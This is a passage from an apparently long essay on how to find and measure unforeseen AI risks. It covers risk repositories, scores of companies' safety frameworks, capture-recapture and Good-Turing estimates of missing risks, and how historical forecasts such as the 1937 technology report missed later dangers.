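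The comparison also could not have revealed a new category, because Rao and colleagues sorted every source into existing categories. Someone searching for unlisted risks should pay more attention to the incidents that fit those categories badly. In the study, a language model classified each incident three times, and the researchers kept the categories that appeared at least twice. A person could look for poor fits by first reading the incidents on which the three runs disagreed.

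### Ideas from language models

Language models can also propose risks directly, and Rao and colleagues describe several tools for this. AHA! presents short fictional scenarios, and a language model or crowdworkers suggest possible harms. ExploreGen generates possible uses of a technology and sorts them by their risk level under the EU AI Act. Farsight shows developers news about related incidents while they build a product and helps them consider who it might affect. RiskRAG draws on incident records and other models' documentation.

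Language models have done better in tests at collecting and sorting risks than at thinking of new ones. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to extract risks from thousands of documents, and its output agreed with human annotators in 90% of a small sample. It produced a list of 3,588 risks, which two of the researchers cut by about a fifth, mainly by removing duplicates. The model covered more documents than a person would have read, but developers had already written down all of the risks it found.

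Organisers of a horizon scan could test whether models can identify unforeseen risks by mixing a model's suggestions with those of the human participants. Scoring is already anonymous, so the scorers wouldn't know which suggestions came from the model. The organisers could then count how many of the model's ideas survived both rounds and were new to the group. People might still learn of some risks earlier, since Seymour and colleagues note that experts can draw on information that is not yet online.

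Human selection matters because a model may discard too few observations. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* reports that a chatbot, when asked whether an observation was a weak signal for public health, didn't answer directly but treated it as one and suggested risks and preventive measures. Someone who screened a hundred observations this way could find all of them treated as signals.

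### What companies and regulators do

Many AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe how they intend to manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them for the organisation SaferAI. Risk identification makes up a quarter of the total score. "Identification of unknown risks" accounts for 20% of that quarter, while classifying known risks and modelling how risks lead to harm account for 40% each.

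For full marks on unknown risks, a company must commit to a process dedicated to finding them before it releases a frontier model. It must also explain what time, resources and access the testers get, what expertise they need, and why all this is adequate. The process may look for new kinds of risk or for new routes to a known one. Work inside the company counts for 70% of this score and work by third parties for 30%:

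score = 0.7 × internal + 0.3 × third-party

Stelling and colleagues separately scored whether companies keep looking for new risks after release.

| Company | Unknown risks, before release | New risks, after release |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 10% | 5% |
| G42 | 7% | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 7% | 5% |
| Meta | 0% | 63% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 10% |
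| Anthropic | 0% | 5% |
| xAI | 0% | 5% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% |

On this scale, 10% means that a framework barely acknowledges the subject. Amazon scored 10% for both internal and third-party work. G42 and NVIDIA scored 10% only for internal work, which has a weight of 0.7, so their total was 7%. Companies could improve most parts of their frameworks by copying each other. One that adopted the best commitments of all twelve would score 54% overall, but still only 10% for unknown risks.

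Meta does much better after release because it plans periodic workshops on new threats and allows for entirely new kinds of risk. But it starts the process of adding a new kind of risk only when a model could carry out a threat scenario from start to finish, which may be too late for lesser harms. OpenAI's framework once included the missing kind of commitment. An early version set up a dedicated workstream for adding new categories of risk and acknowledged that its existing categories were almost certainly incomplete.

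The scores measure written commitments, so they may underrate what companies do in practice. Anthropic, for instance, described open-ended red teaming in research published in 2022 but got no credit because its framework did not mention the practice. Its score is for the May 2025 version of the framework, which the company replaced in February 2026. Still, a company that has never promised to search for unknown risks can stop searching without outsiders noticing.

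The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess four named risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also list other systemic risks that could stem from their model, using evidence that includes serious incidents and monitoring after release. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies must complete the whole process of identifying and assessing risks before major decisions such as releasing a model or updating it significantly.

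The code generally calls for methods at least as good as the state of the art. This could push companies towards open-ended testing, since researchers have already published methods for it, as Stelling and colleagues note. The code's effect will depend on whether regulators accept a brief literature review as a search for further risks.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers familiar subjects such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and effects on jobs, rather than surveying undiscovered risks. It concentrates on "emerging risks", but Bengio and colleagues use this term for risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, some of which are already causing harm.

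### How low to set the bar

Waiting for good evidence is a poor way to filter new risks, because they rarely have much. Cohere leaves AI autonomy and self-replication out of its framework partly because the research on them is young and its methods are immature. Almost any newly discovered risk would be excluded on those grounds. OpenAI and Meta require a risk to be measurable, among other things, which could exclude a danger that nobody has yet designed a test for.

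The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues for a different rule: the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. If p is the probability of a harm, L the size of the loss and c the cost of looking into it, a simple version is to investigate when

p × L > c

A loss a thousand times larger therefore justifies the same attention when it is a thousand times less likely. Price infers that dismissing a possible catastrophe requires much stronger grounds than examining it. Emergency rooms likewise accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack.

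His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather affected the seals in its booster rockets. Engineers at the company that supplied the seals had warned six months earlier of a catastrophe and argued against the launch the day before, but managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while its own engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. For AI that might threaten humanity, Price suggests a better standard is commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights. He regards even this as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

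A bar this low seems to admit every proposed risk. Anyone can describe a danger so large that even a tiny probability seems to justify attention, and can answer doubts about the probability by making the danger larger. Opposite claims can both pass, since "building this system could kill everyone" and "failing to build it could kill everyone" may each have a probability above one in ten million.

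Following Price's advice to listen to experts removes some of these candidates. The advice works well when the experts are as easy to identify as the engineers who designed the shuttle's seals. It helps less with an unforeseen risk, which may belong to a field that doesn't exist yet. Strictly requiring credentials would also bring back the high bar that Price wants to lower.

A better answer is to apply the low bar only to a quick first look. Suppose a search produces 500 candidates. Spending an hour on each, a day on the best 50 and a month on the best five would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly one person's working year. Spending a month on every candidate would take nearly 50 times as long. The ten-minute discussions in the South African scan are this kind of first look.

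A candidate that passes that first look may still not belong on the list. Entirely eliminating a one-in-ten-million extinction risk would make at most a ten-thousandth of the difference that a grand challenge requires. So Price's principle is a good reason not to dismiss ideas unexamined, but it isn't enough to decide which of them belong on the list or what to do about them.

### When publishing a risk adds to it

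Some candidates pass every filter but are still unsafe to publish. Publishing them can create an information hazard, which is a risk that comes from spreading true information, such as a workable idea for an attack. Horizon scans need particular care because they favor ideas that few people have heard of, circulate them to the whole group and then publish the highest-ranked ones.

The harm from publishing a risk depends on who can use the information. A report that AI agents tend to copy each other's decisions mostly helps people who want to prevent this, while a description of a cheap new way to make a pathogen mostly helps an attacker, at least until there is a defence. Searchers who are unsure whether an idea is safe to publish can show it to one or two specialists before they submit it to a larger group.

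Often the details are the dangerous part, so a public list can include "misuse of AI tools for designing proteins" while only a few people see the method. The public entry is enough to attract funding and attention. Stelling and colleagues ask companies to publish their risk models with dangerous information removed. Companies already make some use of this division. Microsoft promises to take care over information hazards when it publishes test results, and Anthropic commits to telling organisations such as government AI safety institutes about worrying capabilities related to weapons of mass destruction.

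Secrecy also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't correct a mistaken entry they have never seen, and managers can more easily ignore a warning that stays inside the organisation, as the one about the shuttle's seals did. It therefore makes sense to withhold only what an attacker would need and publish the rest. A restricted entry should also have a review date, because once attackers have learned of a method elsewhere, keeping it secret only hinders the people who could defend against it.

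## Measuring how complete a list is

People who compile a list of risks can't count the ones they haven't found, but they can test indirectly how complete the list is. They can compare it with a larger collection of known risks, check whether new sources still add new categories, or use the overlap between separately written lists to estimate how many risks all of them missed.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks copied from other people's lists, makes all three tests possible for AI. *The AI risk repository* (*Patterns*, 2026), the paper that describes it, covers 1,725 entries from 74 documents.

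### How researchers built the MIT repository

In April 2024, the team searched an index of academic papers and seven preprint servers for documents that classify AI risks. Together with citations and experts' suggestions, this produced 17,288 distinct records. Two people screened titles and abstracts using software that learns from their decisions and moves likely matches to the front, so they could stop after 7,945 records. They kept 43 documents: 21 from the search, 13 from following citations and nine from experts. By December 2025, people had recommended another 122 documents, and the team had added 31.

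The team copied out each risk word for word and then sorted the entries by type of harm. It started from a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models by Weidinger and colleagues, which had 20 categories, and changed the categories whenever entries did not fit. For example, the original taxonomy had no good place for AI systems that malfunction or act against their users, or for races between developers. The final version has 24 categories, called subdomains, such as "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". The team could place 1,506 entries. Most of the other 219 were too vague to sort or did not describe a risk.

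The repository's team left out documents in languages other than English and, as a rule, documents about a single industry, place or type of risk, so the repository may be missing dangers that only specialists have described. One person sorted each entry, and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would sort the entries the same way.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of a reference set of risks that a list contains. To measure it against the repository, someone assigns each entry on the list to a subdomain and counts the subdomains with at least one entry. Chin's six catastrophic risks, for example, fall under five subdomains, because the repository puts cyberattacks and weapons in the same one. The list therefore covers 5 of the 24 subdomains, or 21%. The compiler can then check the 19 empty subdomains for omissions. One is the centralisation of power, where the grid of dimensions had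 also shown a serious gap in Chin's list.

Most lists do poorly on this test. The average document in the repository covers eight subdomains, a third of the total, and individual documents cover from one to 20. Familiar harms appear most often, with 63% of the documents mentioning unfair discrimination and 60% mentioning cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. Only 3% (two documents) mention the welfare and rights of AI systems.

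Five documents (7%) mention multi-agent risks, which are harms that arise when AI systems interact, even if each is safe on its own. In one experiment, driving models were trained on American and Indian customs for making way for emergency vehicles. The models all had the goal of clearing a path, but together they blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios.

A reader with time for only a few lists can cover much more than a third of the subdomains by choosing lists that complement each other. The 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues covers 13 subdomains, mostly harms to users and society. A 2025 taxonomy of systemic risks by Uuk and colleagues covers 18, including every subdomain on the safety of AI systems. Only seven appear in both, so the two taxonomies together cover all 24.

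High coverage can be misleading, because a single vague mention is enough to cover a subdomain. A list may also have low coverage because its scope is deliberately narrow. One document in the repository covers only multi-agent risks, so leaving out plagiarism is not a flaw. The test also counts every subdomain equally, although some matter far more than others. Weighting the subdomains requires a separate expert ranking, because the repository has no information on how likely or severe its risks are.

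Coverage also can't reveal risks that are missing from the reference set. A list that covers all 24 subdomains is, at this level of detail, as complete as the other lists combined, but they may all have missed the same risk.

### Saturation

A list is saturated when further sources stop adding new categories. The MIT AI Risk Repository can be tested for saturation because its team has published four versions. Its *Repository Update* (2025) gives the number of documents and the approximate number of entries that each version added. The last column shows how many of the added documents mention multi-agent risks.

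| Version | Documents added | Entries added | Entries per document | Mention multi-agent risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | about 770 | 18 | 0 |
| December 2024 | 13 | about 300 | 23 | 0 |
| April 2025 | 9 | about 600 | 67 | 3 |
| December 2025 | 9 | about 200 | 22 | 2 |

The rounded additions sum to 1,870, which is more than the paper's total of 1,725. The paper's total is the one to use.

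Each entry in the repository is one document's description of a risk, so the number of entries grows whenever new documents list risks, even if none of those risks are new. If 40 documents warn about biased hiring software, the repository gains at least 40 entries for one risk. The number of entries more than doubled in 16 months, but this doesn't necessarily mean that researchers were finding new risks quickly. The jump in April 2025 came from nine documents with unusually long lists.

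The number of subdomains is a better measure, and it has hardly changed. The Paris Peace Forum's *MIT AI Risk Repository* (2025) describes the version with 43 documents, which had 23 subdomains. Adding another 31 documents and about 950 entries brought the total to 24. The new subdomain was multi-agent risks, and the first documents to mention them were added in April 2025.

This suggests that the list is close to saturation at this level of detail, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Only nine documents have arrived since the last new subdomain. If a category appears on a fraction p of all lists, the chance that k further lists all miss it is

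(1 − p)ᵏ

If one list in ten mentions a category, there is a 39% chance that all nine lists omit it. Two of 74 documents mention AI welfare, and for a category that rare, it would take about 110 lists to have a 95% chance of finding it at least once.

The repository team had a similar problem when it screened papers. One of its rules was to stop after 50 irrelevant records in a row. When it reached that point, it still hadn't seen one of four papers it already knew to be important, which the software had placed several thousand records further down. When the team switched to a different model for ordering the records, that paper appeared among the first two. So a long run without anything new may show only that one way of searching has been exhausted, and compilers should try a different kind of source before they stop.

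Saturation also depends on how the compilers draw the categories. As the team developed its taxonomy, the number of categories went from 20 to 24, then to 22, then to 23. Lethal autonomous weapons had their own category at one stage, but the team dropped it. A team that revises its categories until everything fits will find that new entries fit too. As with incident reports, the entries that fit badly deserve the closest look, including some of the 219 the team could not place.

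### Estimating what every list has missed

The first two tests can't measure how many risks are missing from every list. Statisticians can estimate this number from the overlap between lists, and the simplest method needs only two lists.

Suppose two people who have never spoken each write down the AI risks they can think of. The first list has 20 entries, the second has 15, and ten risks appear on both. The first list therefore contains ten of the second person's 15 risks, or two thirds. If the second person's choices are a fair sample of all the risks, the first list should also contain about two thirds of all the risks. Twenty is two thirds of 30, so the estimated total is 30:

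N = (n₁ × n₂) / shared = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

The two lists name 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different risks, which leaves five of the estimated 30 that neither person thought of. This method is called capture-recapture because ecologists use it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then check how many animals in a second catch have marks.

When there are more than two lists, the rare entries are the most useful for estimating what is missing. If many risks appear on only one list, the next list will probably add more. Risks that appear on every list don't help with the estimate.

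Alan Turing worked out the mathematics of this during the Second World War, while he was breaking German ciphers and needed to allow for code elements that he had not yet seen. I. J. Good published the result in 1953. Suppose there are n observations, and f₁ of them belong to categories that appear only once. The probability that the next observation belongs to a new category, known as the unseen mass, is approximately

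f₁ / n

To see why, suppose the observations arrive in random order. The last one is new only if its category appears once in the whole sample. Each observation is equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one is new equals the share of observations whose category appears only once. The next observation has almost the same chance of being new.

*Deciphering the enigma of undetected species, phylogenetic, and functional diversity* (Chao, Chiu and colleagues) applies this to trees in Brazilian rain forest. In the forest interior, ecologists recorded 2,074 trees of 356 species, with 123 species appearing once and 48 twice. Dividing the 123 species seen once by the 2,074 trees gives the unseen mass, which is the chance that the next tree belongs to a species not yet on the list, about 6%.

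The number of missing species can be large even when the unseen mass is small. Anne Chao, one of the paper's authors, had earlier found a formula for the smallest number of missing species consistent with the data. For the forest interior, it gives at least 158, which would be almost a third of all the species there but account for only about 6% of the trees.

A version of the formula works for lists. Suppose ten lists (m = 10) together name 30 different risks (S = 30). Twelve risks appear on exactly one list (Q₁ = 12) and six on exactly two (Q₂ = 6). The calculation has three steps.

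1. By Turing's argument, an eleventh list should add about Q₁/m = 12/10 = 1.2 new risks.
2. A similar argument estimates how easy the rare risks are to find. A risk that has appeared on one list has a chance of about 2Q₂/((m − 1)Q₁) = 12/108, or 11%, of appearing on any further list.
3. The missing risks are presumably no easier to find than those that appeared once. If each has at most an 11% chance of being on the next list, and that list should add 1.2 of them, there must be at least 1.2/0.11, or about 11.

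In one line, this is

S + ((m − 1)/m) × Q₁²/(2Q₂) = 30 + 0.9 × 144/12 = 40.8

So there are about 41 risks in all, and the ten lists together have missed about 11.

With only ten lists, the estimate is very uncertain. Chao and colleagues' method for confidence intervals gives a 95% range of roughly 33 to 71 risks, so between three and 41 could be missing. The estimate can still help someone decide whether to collect more lists. If each missing risk had an 11% chance of appearing on each new list, ten more lists would reveal seven or eight of the estimated 11, though risks that are harder to spot would take more lists to find.

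### The same statistics in software testing

Software testers have a similar problem, because they have to decide whether a program is safe to release without knowing how many defects remain. They have tested these methods more thoroughly than anyone has tested them on lists of risks.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the ecologists' statistics to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes. It treats each input like a captured animal and each distinct behaviour of the program like a species. If a week of fuzzing has found no security flaw, Turing's formula estimates the chance that the next input will reveal one.

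Böhme tested the estimators on six programs, with a total of more than eight months of fuzzing. The estimators were reasonably accurate, even though the fuzzer chose new inputs partly based on what earlier ones had found, which breaks the assumption of random sampling. This is encouraging for lists of risks, because people who write them also build on earlier work. But the estimates improved as the number of inputs grew, and a fuzzer can run millions of inputs, whereas the MIT repository has 74 documents.

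Böhme also suggests using the estimates to decide where to search next. Google's fuzzing service gave more than 50 projects roughly equal time, although testing stopped making progress on some after a few hours and kept making progress on others for days. The organisers of a horizon scan could compare fields in the same way. If the last few economists have only repeated earlier suggestions while each new biologist has added several new ones, the organisers should invite a biologist next.

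Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, estimate how likely a user is to meet a defect that testing missed. They argue that this matters more than the number of defects left, since ten defects behind an obscure menu affect fewer people than one on the sign-in screen. They again divide the number of defects reported once by the number of reports. The result is an upper bound only on average, though they describe it as conservative. In their simulation of a program with 20 equally common defects, 25 reports gave an average estimate of 29%, slightly above the true 28%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true figure in only 53% of runs. A developer who wants a safe bound needs to add a margin for sampling error.

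The method fails on an archive with one entry per defect. Each defect appears only once, however many users have met it, so the formula always gives 100%. Similarly, compilers who merge several lists of risks and delete the duplicates lose the information they need to estimate what is missing. They should keep a record of every source that named each risk.

### When the lists are not independent

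Capture-recapture assumes that a risk's presence on one list has no effect on its chance of being on another. This assumption fails when the lists' authors have read the same papers. Their lists then overlap more than independent lists would, so the estimate of the total number of risks is too low.

In the example with 20 and 15 entries, suppose the second person had read the first list and copied four risks from it. Without those four, the second list would have 11 entries, six of them shared with the first, and the estimated total would be 20 × 11/6, or about 37. By that estimate, about 12 risks would be missing from both lists instead of five.

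The repository includes two taxonomies by Weidinger and colleagues, one from 2021 and one from 2022. Each covers 13 subdomains, and they share at least 12. From that overlap, capture-recapture would estimate a total of no more than 14 subdomains, but the repository has 24. Two lists by the same group are obviously not independent, but less obvious connections are common. Thirteen of the repository's first 43 documents were found by following citations, so their authors had probably read some of the other documents or had readers in common with them.

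The estimate can also be too high. The 2022 taxonomy and the one by Uuk and colleagues cover 13 and 18 subdomains and share seven, which gives an estimate of 13 × 18/7, or about 33 subdomains in total. The overlap is unusually small because the two papers concentrate on different subjects. Two lists alone can't show whether the estimate is too high or too low, so it is better to compare several pairs and see how much the estimates vary.

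People can also collect lists more independently. In the horizon scans described earlier, participants submit ideas privately before any discussion. An organisation could go further and ask groups from different fields or countries to start without reading existing lists. The groups would spend some time rediscovering familiar risks, but the overlap between their lists would be better evidence about what is missing.

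Shared reading is probably the larger problem for lists of AI risks in general, since most of their authors work in one small and recent literature. Of the 74 documents, 93% appeared after 2020. Chao's formula also gives only a minimum, even for independent lists, because some missing risks may be much harder to think of than those that appeared once. An estimate of 11 missing risks therefore usually means at least 11.

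### How the grain changes the estimate

These estimates also depend on how finely the compilers divide the risks. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this with data for training AI models. It estimates the share of situations a model will face that have fewer than a set number of training examples. When that number was five, the share was about 95% both for movement data from wearable sensors and for 275 hospital admissions.

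The estimated share depends on how Pal and colleagues defined a situation, though they present the match as evidence of a general problem. In a public set of sensor data, they first defined 14 situations, each an activity such as walking. Adding the sensor's tilt raised the number of situations to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. The estimated share rose because the same data now contained fewer examples of each situation.

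Merging categories has the opposite effect. Two risks that each appeared on one list become one risk that appeared on two, so merging can never increase the number of categories seen only once. In the MIT repository, none of the 24 subdomains appears in only one document, so the estimated unseen mass is zero. If every differently worded entry were instead treated as a separate risk, most would appear only once, and the estimate would be close to 100%.

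Neither figure is useful on its own. A reasonable compromise is to follow the earlier rule and separate risks only when they call for different actions. Compilers can then repeat the calculation with somewhat broader and narrower categories. If the estimated number of missing risks varies from 3 to 60, they should report that range.

### Why an estimate of zero does not prove completeness

The supplement to *The AI risk repository* shows which subdomains each document covers. AI welfare is the rarest, with two documents, and multi-agent risks come next, with five. Since none appears in only one, Q₁ is zero and Chao's formula adds nothing:

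24 + (73/74) × 0²/(2 × 1) = 24

The same calculation would have given the wrong total in August 2024. Among the first 43 documents, AI welfare was the only subdomain that appeared exactly once, and none appeared exactly twice. When Q₂ is zero, a modified formula replaces Q₁²/(2Q₂) with Q₁(Q₁ − 1)/2, which is zero when Q₁ is 1. The estimated total would therefore have been 23, although multi-agent risks were still missing from the list.

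Turing's formula would have done little better. If each subdomain is counted once per document, the first 43 documents contain 319 mentions, and AI welfare is the only subdomain mentioned exactly once. The estimated chance that the next mention would belong to a new subdomain was therefore 1/319, or 0.3%. In the next 31 documents, five of the 288 mentions (1.7%) concerned multi-agent risks, a subdomain absent from the first 43. Five mentions are few, and earlier remarks about interacting AI systems may be filed under other subdomains. But bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because if every document had a 7% chance of mentioning multi-agent risks, the chance that the first 43 would all miss them was only about 5%.

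More probably, the literature changed as developers began to build AI systems that act with less supervision and deal with each other, and researchers began to write about what could go wrong. The statistics assume that the population being counted does not change. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas likewise say that their estimate applies only to the current version of the software. An estimate for AI may go out of date within months, so compilers should repeat the calculation with recent lists and compare the result with the older one.

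The 24 subdomains still omit at least one broad category, space governance, which is one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's grand challenges. The repository collects risks from developing and using AI, while MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider what AI-driven progress would make possible. However much documents with the narrower scope overlap, the overlap would not reveal a risk outside that scope. A compiler can find such gaps by comparing the list with one based on a different definition of the subject.

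Overlap statistics can estimate how many more risks similar people would name, but they can't put an upper limit on how many risks nobody has thought of yet. A sample of trees from a forest can include species that no botanist has described, but a risk has no chance of appearing on a list until somebody has thought of it. Ten independent lists from 1930 might have overlapped almost perfectly and still all missed AI takeover.

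## What past lists missed

Ord imagines asking the scientific establishment of 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years. He thinks the scientists would have missed most of the risks in *The Precipice*. Physicists discovered nuclear fission only in 1938, he notes, so nuclear weapons would not have been on the list. Engineered pandemics would also have been missing, because nobody demonstrated genetic engineering until the 1960s. The computer did not exist yet, and scientists began to discuss artificial intelligence and its dangers seriously only in the 1950s.

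Climate change is a different sort of miss, because a compiler in 1930 who read widely enough could have included it. The idea that people could warm the planet goes back to 1896, although it gained support only from the 1960s and wide recognition as a risk in the 1980s. Even AI takeover had a precursor of sorts in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first performed in 1921, in which robots wipe out humanity, though a panel of eminent scientists would have been unlikely to consult a play.

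The thought experiment is persuasive, but Ord is guessing what the scientists would have written. Real lists from the period allow a firmer test.

### How to score an old list

Mullins, who has studied the accuracy of long-range forecasts, extracts the forecasts from old documents, finds out whether and when each event happened, and then tests accuracy statistically. Someone scoring a list of risks should also decide, before reading it, how many years ahead to look, how serious a later danger must be to count, and how closely an entry must match that danger. Setting these rules afterwards can make almost any list look good or bad.

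The scorer then counts hits, misses (later major risks that the list lacks) and false alarms (entries that came to nothing). These give two rates:

accuracy = hits / (hits + false alarms)

coverage = hits / (hits + misses)

A cautious list of risks can be highly accurate and still miss most of the real ones. Coverage usually matters more than accuracy for setting priorities, because a false alarm only wastes some attention.

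An entry should be judged by whether the danger became a serious possibility, not just by whether the disaster happened. In *Science in a Complex World*, the astronomer Rees compares the Cold War to Russian roulette, in which five out of six players survive a bet they would have been foolish to accept. People may also have prevented the disaster. EUISS's *What we got wrong*, in which the EU's security research institute reviews its own past statements about the future, says that perhaps the best reason for being wrong is that policy changed.

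When a feared disaster doesn't happen, it is often hard to tell why. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Worried about the future?*, the *Saturday Review* worried in 1974 that a growing population would soon outrun the planet's food and energy. It didn't, but anyone scoring that prediction would have to work out whether the fear was baseless or whether farmers and plant breeders had dealt with the problem in time.

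In a 1902 lecture quoted by Rees, H. G. Wells named seven things that might end the human story: something from space, pestilence, a disease of the atmosphere, poison from a comet's tail, vapour from inside the Earth, new predatory animals, and a drug or madness that wrecks the mind. Ord gives probabilities for nine named risks, and a generous scoring credits Wells with four of them. "Something from space" covers both asteroids and exploding stars, pestilence covers natural pandemics, and the vapour could pass for a supervolcano.

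Wells listed four of the nine risks, all of them natural. Ord's estimates for those four add up to only about 1 in 5,000 over the next hundred years, against 1 in 10 for AI alone. The large risks in Ord's estimates are man-made.

### The report to Roosevelt

In 1937, a subcommittee of the US National Resources Committee published a much more thorough list, *Technological Trends and National Policy*. According to Time's *Whither Technology?*, the sociologist William Ogburn directed the work, which ran to 450,000 words. The report listed inventions and their social effects, so it covered opportunities as well as risks.

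The committee picked out 13 inventions that planners should study immediately. *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, a newspaper summary from the time, lists them all. By a rough count, seven were in wide use within 25 years: the mechanical cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, the photoelectric cell, artificial fibres, synthetic rubber and television. Fax machines took longer. The other five either failed or are matters of opinion: prefabricated houses, car trailers, petrol made from coal, steep-flight aircraft and "tray agriculture" (growing crops without soil). Steep-flight aircraft, for instance, might count as a success if helicopters qualify.

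The committee also predicted some social effects well. It warned that the cotton picker could send surplus workers from the South into northern and western cities, with possibly catastrophic effects on black Americans, and that air conditioning might draw factories to warmer regions. It worried about the use of television for propaganda.

The physicist Townes (1993), in *Surprise and Sociology in Multi-Disciplinary Sciences*, looked back at a 1937 report to Roosevelt on the next 25 years of technology. He does not give its title, but it is almost certainly the same one. He was struck by how much the experts had left out: antibiotics, nuclear energy, jet aircraft, rockets, radar, the transistor, computers, lasers and genetic engineering. With these nine misses and the seven clear hits, coverage is 7/16, or 44%. Accuracy is 7/13, or 54%, if the other six entries all count as failures.

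These figures are only approximate. The 13 inventions are a selection from a very long report, and Townes, who helped invent the laser, chose the misses more than fifty years later. Genetic engineering may not belong among them, because the 25-year period ended in 1962 and Ord says only that it was first demonstrated in the 1960s. The difference in risk is clearer, because nuclear energy, rockets, computers and genetic engineering lie behind the largest man-made risks on Ord's list, while none of the committee's 13 inventions does.

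A lenient scorer could still credit the committee with foreseeing nuclear weapons. According to *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, the report noted that chemistry was rapidly producing new "agencies of destruction". That phrase covers almost any weapon, but nobody could have used it to prepare for an atomic bomb.

Some of the developments the report missed had already begun. Alexander Fleming had done his work on antibiotics about eight years before the report. Rocket research was under way at the California Institute of Technology, where Townes was a student. Its sponsor told students to keep quiet about it because science fiction had made rockets disreputable and he did not want the public to know. A committee that consulted only respected people about accepted subjects would probably have missed this research.

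Fission was harder to foresee. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed the idea of power from the atom as "moonshine" a few years earlier, and Townes recalls that many American scientists agreed with him. The discovery of fission proved them wrong the year after the report.

The committee based its theory of how much warning people could expect on 19 useful inventions introduced between 1888 and 1913. On average, 24 years passed between the first working model or patent and the first practical use. Commercial success took another 14 years and important use 12 more, about 50 years in all. If that average held for every invention, anything important in 1962 would already have existed as a working model in 1937, and a careful survey of laboratories and patent offices would find it. But only seven years separated the discovery of fission from the first atomic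 bomb. The average came from peacetime inventions, so it did not account for how fast a government at war could develop one with unlimited money.

Other forecasts from the same era did about as well. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to it. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, so the committee's success with the cotton picker was unusual. The British politician Lord Birkenhead made a more typical forecast in a 1930 book about the world in 2030. He expected people to grow embryos in flasks but, as Rees notes, could not imagine a woman as a political leader.

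Many of the AI risks people now list are effects of the technology. Someone who correctly predicts that AI agents will run companies could still be wrong about how that will affect politics.

### Nuclear winter

Sometimes a list includes a danger, but its compilers have missed how it would do the most damage. Soon after 1945, people were discussing whether nuclear war could end humanity, but scientists did not describe nuclear winter until 1982 and 1983. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world. This now seems to be the mechanism most likely to make nuclear war an existential risk.

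Ord thinks the early fear was reasonable even though nobody had yet found the right mechanism. Someone scoring predictions by broad category would agree and count a hit. But missing nuclear winter was a serious omission for anyone deciding how to prepare. Shelters help against blast and fallout, while a nuclear winter also calls for stored food and ways to grow more with little sunlight.

Watching for new inventions would not have revealed the risk of nuclear winter, because the weapons already existed. Someone had to work out what the smoke from a nuclear war would do to the climate. Current lists of AI risks may have similar gaps under entries such as "loss of control", so compilers should not assume that research on a familiar risk is finished.

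### Early lists of AI risks

There has been less time to see what lists of AI risks missed, but Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks is old enough for a rough test. It covers AI takeover, since it lists a badly programmed superintelligence among its sudden extinction scenarios. Three concerns that had become prominent by 2025 are a harder test.

| Later concern | Closest entry in 2002 | Score |
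|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI to seize power | A repressive totalitarian world regime | Outcome listed, route missing |
| Gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over work and decisions | The erosion of human values or potential by evolutionary competition | Partial |
| The welfare of AI systems | None | Miss |

Bostrom anticipated two of the three as broad outcomes, at least in part, but none of the specific mechanisms. The automated armies that worry MacAskill and Moorhouse, for example, call for different precautions from those that a general warning about totalitarianism would suggest. AI welfare was missing even though philosophers had already argued for decades about whether machines could be conscious. This was partly because of how Bostrom defined the subject, since mistreating digital minds could be a moral disaster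 without destroying humanity's potential.

The 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues had no suitable category for AI systems that act against their users, although Bostrom had described an extreme case of this risk twenty years earlier. The risk had therefore been foreseen, and the taxonomy probably left it out because its subject was the language models of the time.

These results are more encouraging than the 1937 report, since most of the later concerns had a recognisable precursor. But the people who wrote the later lists had often read Bostrom. Shared reading makes an early list look better, because its entries influence what later writers consider important, just as it distorts capture-recapture estimates.

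### Scoring the futurists

People who write about the future for a living have left far more predictions than any committee. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asked the research firm Arb to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and none of their fiction, and rated each prediction for difficulty and correctness. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

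| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Accuracy | Accuracy on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

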